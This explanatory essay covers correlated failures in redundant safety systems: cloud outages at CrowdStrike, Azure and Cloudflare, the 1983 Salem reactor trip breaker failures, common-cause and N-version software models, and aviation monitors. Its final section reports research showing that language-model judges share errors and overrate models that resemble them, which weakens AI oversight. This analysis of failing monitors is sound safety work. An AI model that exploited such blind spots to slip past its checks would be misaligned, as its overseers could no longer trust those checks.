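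CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update, but many of the others were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. On 29 July, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

### Staged rollout and its limits

Before the crash, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates had no such stages, because CrowdStrike designed them for a rapid response to new threats. After the crash, it began sending them to a small test group first and then to increasingly larger groups, waiting after each stage to look for problems. It also let customers choose when and where to install them.

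A staged rollout limits how many machines a bad update can reach before anyone has seen its effects. Suppose a company has 8 million computers to update and releases to 1% of them at first, to 10% after an hour and to the rest after two hours. If an update crashes computers immediately and the company stops the rollout within 20 minutes, the update reaches at most 80,000 machines. If the company needs 90 minutes, it reaches up to 800,000. The drawback is that most customers wait two hours for protection against a new attack.

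Staged rollout fails if the harm appears only after the rollout has finished, as happened to Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers websites through more than 200 locations. Microsoft released customers' new settings in several stages and checked for errors at each, but the whole process took only about 5 to 10 minutes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how faulty settings passed every check on 29 October 2025 because the servers loaded them normally and crashed only later, during a delayed clean-up task. By then the settings had reached every location and entered the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for undoing bad changes. Each crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

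Earlier that month, the staged system had correctly blocked a different fault, but engineers then bypassed the system during a manual clean-up. The resulting outage on 9 October mainly affected Europe and Africa.

Microsoft has since removed the bypass and made its servers finish processing new settings before reporting success, so a crash should show up within ten seconds at every stage. It also added stages and longer waits, which increased the rollout time to about 45 minutes. In December 2025 it was preparing to add a "Food Taster" to each server. This isolated process handles no customer traffic and loads new settings before the rest of the server does, so that faulty settings crash only the Food Taster.

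### Cloudflare: a size limit that stopped traffic

A limit can also cause an outage. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its modules uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of features, the traits it uses to make this prediction, and Cloudflare sends a new file to its whole network every few minutes. The software reserves memory for the features in advance to save time, so it was limited to 200 features, and the model was using about 60.

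On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries, which took the file over the limit. According to Cloudflare's chief executive, in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the code detected the oversized file, but its programmers had not written any way to handle that error, so the software crashed and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. An older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots blocked many real visitors.

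The limit correctly detected a bad file, and rejecting that file and keeping the previous one would have been enough to prevent the outage. The crash was especially hard to diagnose because only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. It repeatedly recovered and failed, and engineers suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 UTC, about three hours after the failures began, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

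Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing similar outages, concluded that traffic should have continued even with the bot module broken. That is, the module should have failed open, as Stripe's rate limiters do, even though this would have let more bots through for a few hours. Failing open would be riskier for a security check that attackers might be able to crash on purpose, and a login system that failed open would admit anyone. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that its systems now use the last good settings where possible. Otherwise, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service.

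Cloudflare also extended staged rollout to its settings. Like CrowdStrike, it had released software gradually but sent other changes everywhere at once, and a new setting could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. On 5 December 2025, another instant change caused a 25-minute outage that affected 28% of the applications behind its network. Most internal changes to settings now go out in stages and are automatically reversed if errors rise.

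The effort to make changes safer led to another outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff had removed these by hand when customers asked. A new automated task was meant to find and delete only the blocks awaiting removal. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the fault to a request that left its filter value empty. The receiving software returned every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them all.

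The task worked through the list gradually, and an engineer shut it down after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or roughly 22 a minute. At that pace, it would have needed another two and a half hours to remove the rest. The slow pace saved most customers from harm, but the damage was not easy to undo because the task had also deleted some of the settings that linked addresses to Cloudflare's services. Engineers finished restoring them at 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after stopping the task.

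Cloudflare said it would add a circuit breaker that stops changes when a process withdraws addresses too quickly or too widely. A breaker set to trip at 100 withdrawals would have stopped the task in under five minutes, before Cloudflare's engineers knew that something was wrong.

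## Salem nuclear plant: two reactor trip breakers that failed together

Salem Unit 1 is a pressurised water reactor in New Jersey. Its control rods can stop the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. Electric power holds the rods out of the core while the reactor runs. If that power is cut, the rods drop in and the reaction shuts down, which engineers call a trip or a scram. In February 1983 the automatic trip system failed twice in four days, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

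That system is a backstop for the plant's ordinary controls. It measures quantities such as the water level in the steam generators, and when one passes a threshold, it signals two circuit breakers to open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the breakers are in series on the power supply to the rods, so the rods drop if either one opens. Both breakers receive the signal at the same time, whereas on a power line the backup breaker waits for the first to act.

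### Why two breakers seemed enough

If each breaker fails to open once in 1,000 attempts and the two fail independently, both fail together once in a million attempts. One in 1,000 was a realistic failure rate for a US reactor trip breaker. An NRC task force reached that figure in NUREG-1000, its 1983 report on the wider lessons of Salem, after excluding Salem's own failures, according to minutes from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS, 1983). Minogue (1983) noted in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* that a reactor of the time had about ten disturbances a year that could require a trip. At that rate, one reactor would have a double failure about once in 100,000 years.

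Before Salem, NRC staff estimated that the trip system at plants built by Westinghouse, which supplied Salem's reactor, would fail about 3 times in 100,000 demands. Estimates in a 1978 staff report ranged from 0.3 to 11 failures per 100,000 demands, depending partly on whether analysts counted experience with naval reactors, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*. In 1981, the agency proposed rules for extra equipment. Most comments came from utilities, and the most common was that the industry didn't need such a rule.

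The breakers' main trip device, the undervoltage trip, also looked safe. It opens the breaker when its coil loses power, so a cut wire or a dead power supply would shut down the reactor. Each breaker had a second device, the shunt trip, which opens the breaker when its coil receives power. The manual command went to both devices, but the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage trip.

### The failures of 22 and 25 February 1983

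A trip breaker at Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, had already stuck during a test in August 1982. On 6 January 1983 a Unit 2 breaker stuck during a real trip, but the other one opened and shut down the reactor, according to the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*. Workers then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage trip on the stuck breaker and on all of Unit 1's trip breakers, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. Unit 1's breakers opened correctly on 20 February.

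Two days later, Unit 1 was starting up and had reached 20% power when it lost part of its electrical supply. The water level in the steam generators fell quickly, and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator who had seen the level falling tripped the reactor manually about three seconds later, without realising that the automatic trip had failed. The review afterwards focused on why the operator had needed to step in, and nobody noticed that the breakers had not responded.

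On 25 February, Unit 1 was at 12% power during another startup when the water level fell and both breakers failed again. The operators tripped the reactor 25 seconds later, according to the plant owner's account, *Licensee Event Report* (Frahm, 1983). They had first suspected a fault in the indicator that shows a trip signal. NRC inspectors arrived the next day, and their questions led the owner to re-examine the computer printout from 22 February (Dircks, 1983, *Salem Restart Status Report*). It showed that the same failure had happened that day.

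Neither failure damaged the reactor. The power was low, and the operators were already at the right control panel for the startup. At full power, the pressure in a Westinghouse reactor that failed to trip could have passed its emergency limit in about 100 seconds, so a 25-second delay would have used a quarter of that time. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at about 0.23% for each event, assuming a 10% chance that the operators would not have tripped the reactor by hand. The 0.23% estimate is probably too high, because the model did not allow for the low power.

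### A sticking latch in both breakers

When an undervoltage trip loses power, a latch should release a lever, which lifts a bar and opens the breaker. At Salem the latches stuck. The possible causes Dircks lists include dirt, wear, corrosion, poor lubrication and more frequent use than the designers intended. NRC staff thought these had a cumulative effect, that wear was the most probable cause, and that proper maintenance would have minimised the problem.

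The lever also had little force to spare. Westinghouse expected the bar to need at most 31 ounces of force when new, but in March investigators measured 38 ounces on one Unit 1 breaker. ACRS members learned that no one, including the breaker makers, had specifically established how reliable the undervoltage device was. The makers had relied on the breakers' long record outside the nuclear industry, but most of that experience was with the shunt trip.

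Both breakers had the same design, and both were poorly maintained. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on them since they were installed, although Westinghouse had recommended it in 1974, after a breaker stuck at another plant. Westinghouse's letter, reproduced in the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), advised cleaning and light lubrication every six months at first. The work orders for the January 1983 maintenance described it as not safety-related, so it received no quality assurance review. The work also did not follow Westinghouse's latest advice.

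NRC investigators listed corrosion from improper lubrication during that January maintenance as one possible contributor to the failures. If they were right, the maintenance prompted by one stuck breaker on Unit 2 weakened both breakers on Unit 1. Doing the same work on every device at once is efficient, but it can repeat a mistake in all of them.

The manual command succeeded because it powered the shunt trips, which did not depend on the stuck latches. NRC rules did not require the shunt trips to meet safety-grade standards, and the plant's safety analysis did not assume they would work.

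### The beta-factor model

Engineers can estimate the effect of such shared causes with the beta-factor model, which appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The model applies to devices whose failures can go unnoticed until the next test. Its inputs are λ, the rate of hidden failures per hour for one device; β, the fraction of those failures that disable both devices at once; and τ, the number of hours between tests.

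At t hours after a test, the probability that one device has failed is about λt. Averaged over the whole interval, this gives λτ/2. For two independent devices, the probability that both have failed is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3. (Squaring λτ/2 would give a quarter instead of a third. The true figure is higher because both devices are most likely to be broken at the same time, late in the interval.)

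Shared causes split each device's failure rate into two parts. Independent failures occur at the rate (1 − β)λ, and shared failures behave like those of a single device with the rate βλ. The probability that neither device works when needed is therefore about

P ≈ (1 − β)²(λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years, and staff test the devices once a year, so τ is 8,760 hours. One device alone then fails on about 0.44% of demands. If two devices were independent, both would fail on 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ of demands. If 5% of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.05), the independent term is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the shared term is 2.19 × 10⁻⁴. They add up to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than nine times the probability of a double failure if the devices were independent.

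This is another form of the conditional miss rate. When the first device is broken, the second would also be broken about 0.6% of the time if the devices failed independently, but 5.5% of the time with β at 5%.

| Share of failures that disable both devices (β) | Double failures per million demands, yearly tests | Double failures per million demands, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 | 0.2 |
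| 1% | 69 | 4 |
| 5% | 242 | 18 |
| 10% | 459 | 37 |

Testing twelve times as often divides the independent term by 144 but the shared term by only 12. A third identical device would help even less, because in this model a shared cause disables all three. With yearly tests and β at 5%, it would lower the total from 242 to about 219 per million.

The model assumes that devices fail at a constant rate and that tests find every fault. Neither was true at Salem, where the latches had worn with age and earlier tests had missed the problem. Engineers also have to estimate β from few past failures or from judgement. Up to 1983, Westinghouse trip systems had failed once in 4,975 demands, counting Salem as one failure. Based on that single case, the failure rate is about 2 in 10,000, or 200 times the one-in-a-million figure for independent breakers.

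### Testing breakers that rarely act

Each month, Salem's staff tripped one of the two breakers through its undervoltage device, so each breaker had this test every two months. They also opened the breakers every week with the shunt trip, which showed that the breakers could move but did not check the latches that the automatic signal relied on. These extra operations may have added to the wear. The NRC required the plant to test the shunt trip monthly instead of weekly, and to test the undervoltage trip before any startup unless staff had done so in the previous seven days.

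A latch that sticks only sometimes can pass a test by luck. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a breaker passed its test and failed a few days later, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983). A breaker at the McGuire plant in North Carolina failed intermittently in successive tests. A document on Salem's proposed test programme would have allowed a failed breaker to stay in consideration if it then passed enough further trials. The NRC's consultants objected that even one failure to trip indicated severe problems in the mechanism, and the agency agreed.

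Timing a breaker's trip reveals more than recording whether it opened, because a slow trip can warn of a failure to trip. A common type of General Electric breaker should respond in less than a tenth of a second, but three at Maine Yankee took 1.9, 2.7 and 10.3 seconds. All three worked normally after cleaning and lubrication. NRC staff wanted Salem to time its breakers every month.

Every real trip can serve as a test of the complete system, but only if someone checks the records afterwards. On 22 February the manual trip came so soon after the automatic signal that it hid the failure. E. Epler, a consultant to ACRS, worried that telling operators to trip the reactor immediately would conceal more such failures. NRC staff replied that operators should not troubleshoot while the reactor is running. They preferred an immediate manual trip and a later check of whether the automatic one had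 worked. This approach is sensible, provided that the check is done before anyone restarts the reactor.

### A second trip device and the 1984 rule

The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), usually called Generic Letter 83-28, required plants to find the cause of each unplanned shutdown before restarting, test safety equipment after maintenance, and identify which components safety depended on. For plants like Salem, the main equipment change was to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well as the undervoltage trip.

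San Onofre in California already had this connection. Four of its trip breakers failed undervoltage tests in March 1983, but the NRC found that the reactors would still have shut down because every shunt trip worked. However, the undervoltage and shunt trips act on the same breaker, so having both does not help if the breaker itself cannot move. In July 1987 a trip breaker at McGuire jammed mechanically and did not open even on manual command, according to an NRC bulletin (1988).

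Salem's two breakers provided redundancy (more than one device for the same job) but not diversity (different kinds of device). In June 1984 the NRC adopted a rule on "anticipated transients without scram" (ATWS), in which an expected disturbance, such as a loss of cooling water to the steam generators, coincides with a failure to trip. The rule, 10 CFR 50.62 (*Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*), requires backup equipment that is independent of the trip system and diverse from it.

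The requirements depend on the type of reactor. All pressurised water reactors, including those made by Westinghouse, must have diverse equipment that stops the turbine and starts an auxiliary supply of water to the steam generators. Those made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a separate, diverse system for cutting power to the control rods. Boiling water reactors, in which the water boils in the core, must have another way to insert the rods and a system that can inject boron, which also absorbs neutrons.

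That last requirement keeps heat flowing out of the core, which limits the rise in pressure, but it does not shut down the reactor. As the water in the core warms, it normally slows the nuclear reaction, which gives operators more time to insert the rods or inject boron.

Westinghouse plants like Salem did not have to install a second system for dropping the rods. The Salem task force had recommended one because these plants used the fewest trip breakers and had little diversity, and NRC staff proposed it in July 1983, but the Commission decided against it in December 1984. Westinghouse plants generally had more capacity to relieve pressure. Warming water would slow the reaction too little during only about 1% of their operating time, compared with up to half of a fuel cycle at the other two makers' plants.

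William Kerr, who chaired the ACRS meeting in May 1983, questioned whether diversity addressed the right problem. The task force had blamed poor maintenance and management but recommended new equipment, and Kerr asked, "How does this fix match the problem?" Roger Mattson of the NRC replied that diversity addressed one part of the problem, since Westinghouse breakers without an automatic shunt trip were prone to common-cause failure, and that other measures would deal with maintenance and management. A neglected diverse system could still fail, but it would be less likely to fail for the same reason at the same time.

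### What diversity costs and what it leaves shared

NRC staff estimated in 1983 that the proposed changes would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant. Diverse equipment also needs its own spare parts, procedures and training, and it can shut down a plant by mistake. The NRC's later review of the rule found that the industry had spent about $166 million, less than half the $354 million originally estimated, largely because the new equipment caused fewer false trips than expected.

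The rule requires independence only "from sensor output" onwards, so the old and new systems may use the same sensors. If a shared sensor shows a normal water level while the level is falling, neither system will respond. Westinghouse's trip system reduces this risk by measuring several different quantities. The text of the rule also doesn't require separate power supplies or maintenance staff, although a team that lubricates one system wrongly could do the same to another. Different hardware can wear out in different ways. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain design mistakes, and an experiment with 27 separately written programs tested whether those mistakes would differ.

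Both ways of cutting power to the control rods also depend on the same rods, so adding the second does not help if the rods cannot drop. After the rule took effect, plants began to keep fuel in the reactor for longer, which in some cases bent the fuel assemblies and made rods enter slowly or incompletely. Nobody had considered this problem when writing the rule.

In a review completed in 2001, the NRC found no total failure of a trip system after 1984, but such a short record cannot establish how reliable the systems are. Counting whole-system failures at Westinghouse plants up to 1995, including Salem, gave a failure probability of 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. A model built from the failure rates of individual components, using only data from 1984 onwards, gave 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. As reactors needed to trip less often, automatic trips fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to 0.5 in the late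 1990s. The NRC judged that this had reduced the risk more than the added equipment had.

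## The 27-version experiment: do separately built checks fail separately?

Copying a program does not protect against its design mistakes, because every copy contains them. In the late 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams separately write a program to the same specification, a document stating what the program must do. All the programs then run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer.

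If separate teams make separate mistakes, their programs would fail together as rarely as Salem's two breakers seemed to. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used a pair near Gothenburg that turned the signals red if their outputs differed. Some advocates argued that each program in such a system could be less reliable than a program working alone would have to be.

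All of this assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

### A million simulated radar readings

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, was whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions only by email.

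Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set of tests, because a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them. All 27 then ran on a million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

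Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

To find out how often independent programs would fail together, let p₁, p₂ and so on be their individual failure rates. The chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

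P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this formula predicts about 126 such inputs in a million. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

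Some pairs were far more dependent than this average suggests. The table compares four pairs, each with one program from Virginia and one from California. The expected number is the product of the two programs' failure counts divided by a million.

| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
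| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Program 20 failed on every input on which program 8 failed, so its conditional miss rate as a backstop for program 8 was 100%, even though its overall failure rate of less than one input in 1,000 would make it look excellent. Program 22 failed ten times as often as program 20, but its failures overlapped with program 6's only slightly more than chance would predict. Many other pairs had no failures in common.

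About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the arithmetic had limited precision. When three points lie in a straight line, the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

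Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods. Neither the specification nor copying caused them. Experience offered little protection, since the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

### The advocates' objections

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticised the experiment for several years, as did three former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

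The critics called the students' methods casual and 200 acceptance tests far too few, and said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had also tested their own programs and that the average failure rate was only 0.0007, lower than in any UCLA experiment with published rates. They also cited later work by Leveson and T. J. Shimeall, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. People who write tests may overlook the same awkward cases as people who write programs.

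Avizienis and a colleague also reported different results from their own study at UCLA, in which six programs had only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But this result counts faults, while a voter is affected by failures, and Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence.

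Another objection was that the missile problem, with its six-page specification, was too small to allow much diversity. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, but partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which Knight and Leveson argued left its programmers less room to differ. Both sets of programs were tiny by industrial standards, so neither experiment provides much evidence about faults in the connections between parts of a large system.

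The critics had a better case on what should count as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority failed, because a system that gives no answer has also failed. Their definition is fair for an aircraft that has to keep flying, but on a railway where disagreement turns the signals red, two programs that fail in different ways only delay a train.

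NASA then repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. The study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. According to Knight and Leveson, the programmers followed a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and one of the critics belonged to the research group.

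Voting still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three. The published failure counts imply that the group's rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three therefore failed roughly 40 times as often as the usual assumption of independence would predict.

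### Why some inputs defeat many programs

Programs can fail together even if their programmers never meet and have no habits in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a quantity they called the intensity of coincident errors, θ(x). Of all the programs people might write to the specification, θ(x) is the proportion that would fail on input x. An easy input has a θ near zero, and an input on which half of the programs would fail has a θ of 0.5.

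Pick two programs at random and give them the same input. The chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one program does not affect the choice of the other. Now average over all the inputs the programs will meet in use, writing E for the average:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The usual calculation gives only the first term, (E[θ])². The second term is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as independent programs would, and equally often only if every input is equally hard.

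Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each causing half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail at a rate of 0.005² = 0.000025. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second has a 50% chance of failing too.

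The table keeps the average failure rate at 0.5% and changes only how concentrated the failures are.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Share of programs that fail on them | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.000025 | the same |
| 10% | 5% | 0.00025 | 10 times |
| 1% | 50% | 0.0025 | 100 times |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.005 | 200 times |

In the last row, a second program adds nothing. The beta-factor model for hardware such as Salem's breakers assumes that joint failures have a separate shared cause, but here programs can fail together even if they share only the problem they are trying to solve.

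Adding programs to a majority vote helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if programs failed independently. When more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, if 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time.

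The formula gives an average over possible pairs, so a particular pair can do much better or worse, as pairs of the 27 programs did. It also requires values of θ that nobody knows in advance.

### Deliberately different methods

Separation alone leaves both teams free to choose the same approach. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore extended the model to teams that must use different methods. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB, and the chance of joint failure becomes

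P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. With a negative covariance, two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose method A again fails half the time on 1% of inputs. Method B also fails on 0.5% of inputs overall, but it fails only 10% of the time on A's hard inputs and 40% of the time on a different 1%. They fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005. That is 20 times the rate for independent programs but a fifth of the rate for two programs that both use method A. If B never failed on A's hard inputs, the two would never fail together.

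Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. A diverse reactor trip system helps most if the conditions that make one device stick don't affect the other.

So far, it is only a theoretical possibility that separately built programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Engineers can't assume it, and testing can't easily confirm it. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million realistic tests with no joint failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

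### A complex check backed by a very simple one

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code. It was too complex for anyone to claim that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to calculate the benefit of pairing a complex system, A, with a simple one, B, without knowing which inputs are hard. The method uses A's ordinary failure rate, pA, and the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail, pB. The paper calls a system with no such fault "perfect".

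B can fail only if it has a fault. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault)

= P(A fails, given that B has a fault) × P(B has a fault)

= pA × pB

The last step works because B's fault, if it has one, is always present, so learning about it does not reveal whether the next input will be hard for A. By contrast, learning that B had just failed on an input would suggest that the input is hard. The result is an upper limit because, at worst, a faulty B fails whenever A does.

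Suppose the shop's gate wrongly approves one in ten refunds above the $50 limit. A few lines of separate code behind it block any payment over $50, and this code has a 1% chance of containing a fault. The chance that an oversized refund gets past both is then at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Out of 1,000 oversized requests, the gate lets through 100. There is a 99% chance that the block is perfect and stops them all, and a 1% chance that it isn't and might stop none. On average, at most one payment per 1,000 requests gets past both, but the losses would not be steady. The shop would probably lose nothing, with a small chance of losing a great deal.

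The 1% has to be the chance of any fault. If it were the share of oversized requests that the block misses, the gate might miss all the same requests, and the limit would be 0.01, ten times higher.

The formula also assumes that both probabilities are known. The shop may be unsure how good its programmers are, and the same people may have written both checks. Suppose they are equally likely to be careful, with pA = 0.05 and pB = 0.001, or careless, with pA = 0.15 and pB = 0.019. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.01, but the limit rises to 0.00145 because careless programmers write both a worse gate and a worse block.

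To allow for this and for shared causes such as a faulty sensor, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the probability of a problem that defeats both systems. The limit becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C, so improving either system alone could at best halve the total. They admit that nobody has much experience of estimating pB. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, allows the second system to be "quasi-perfect", meaning that it may have faults but fails so rarely that they make no practical difference.

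The most demanding condition is that the specification be correct, because a mathematical proof can show only that the code meets it. Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" only if it never fails in a way that matters, so pB has to include the chance of a bad specification. A proof that the shop's code blocks every payment over $50 would not stop a program from splitting a $500 refund into ten payments of $50. Likewise, the backup relay that started the 1965 blackout worked as it was set.

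On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had a separate low-fuel warning, but its designers had set the warning computer to ignore it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One of those computers could not send commands to the pumps but still counted as healthy, so no warning appeared.

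The other case involved a monitor that acted when it should not have. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays as they tried to recover. The monitor had met its specification. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in perfecting a monitor whose trip signal is a poor guide to the danger.

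### Shared errors among language models

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again, now that language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Developers also use one model to check another's work. Even models from different companies may fail on the same questions, because companies train them on similar material and some questions may be hard for all of them.

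*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

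Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is. Agreement on a wrong answer also differs from the conditional miss rate, since two models can both be wrong but give different answers. This agreement matters when one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, since a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

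Two very accurate models will usually agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far agreement exceeds chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simple version of this measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above 82%, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were.

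Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, harder questions explained little of this trend. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For instance, one Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. The researchers note that these correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

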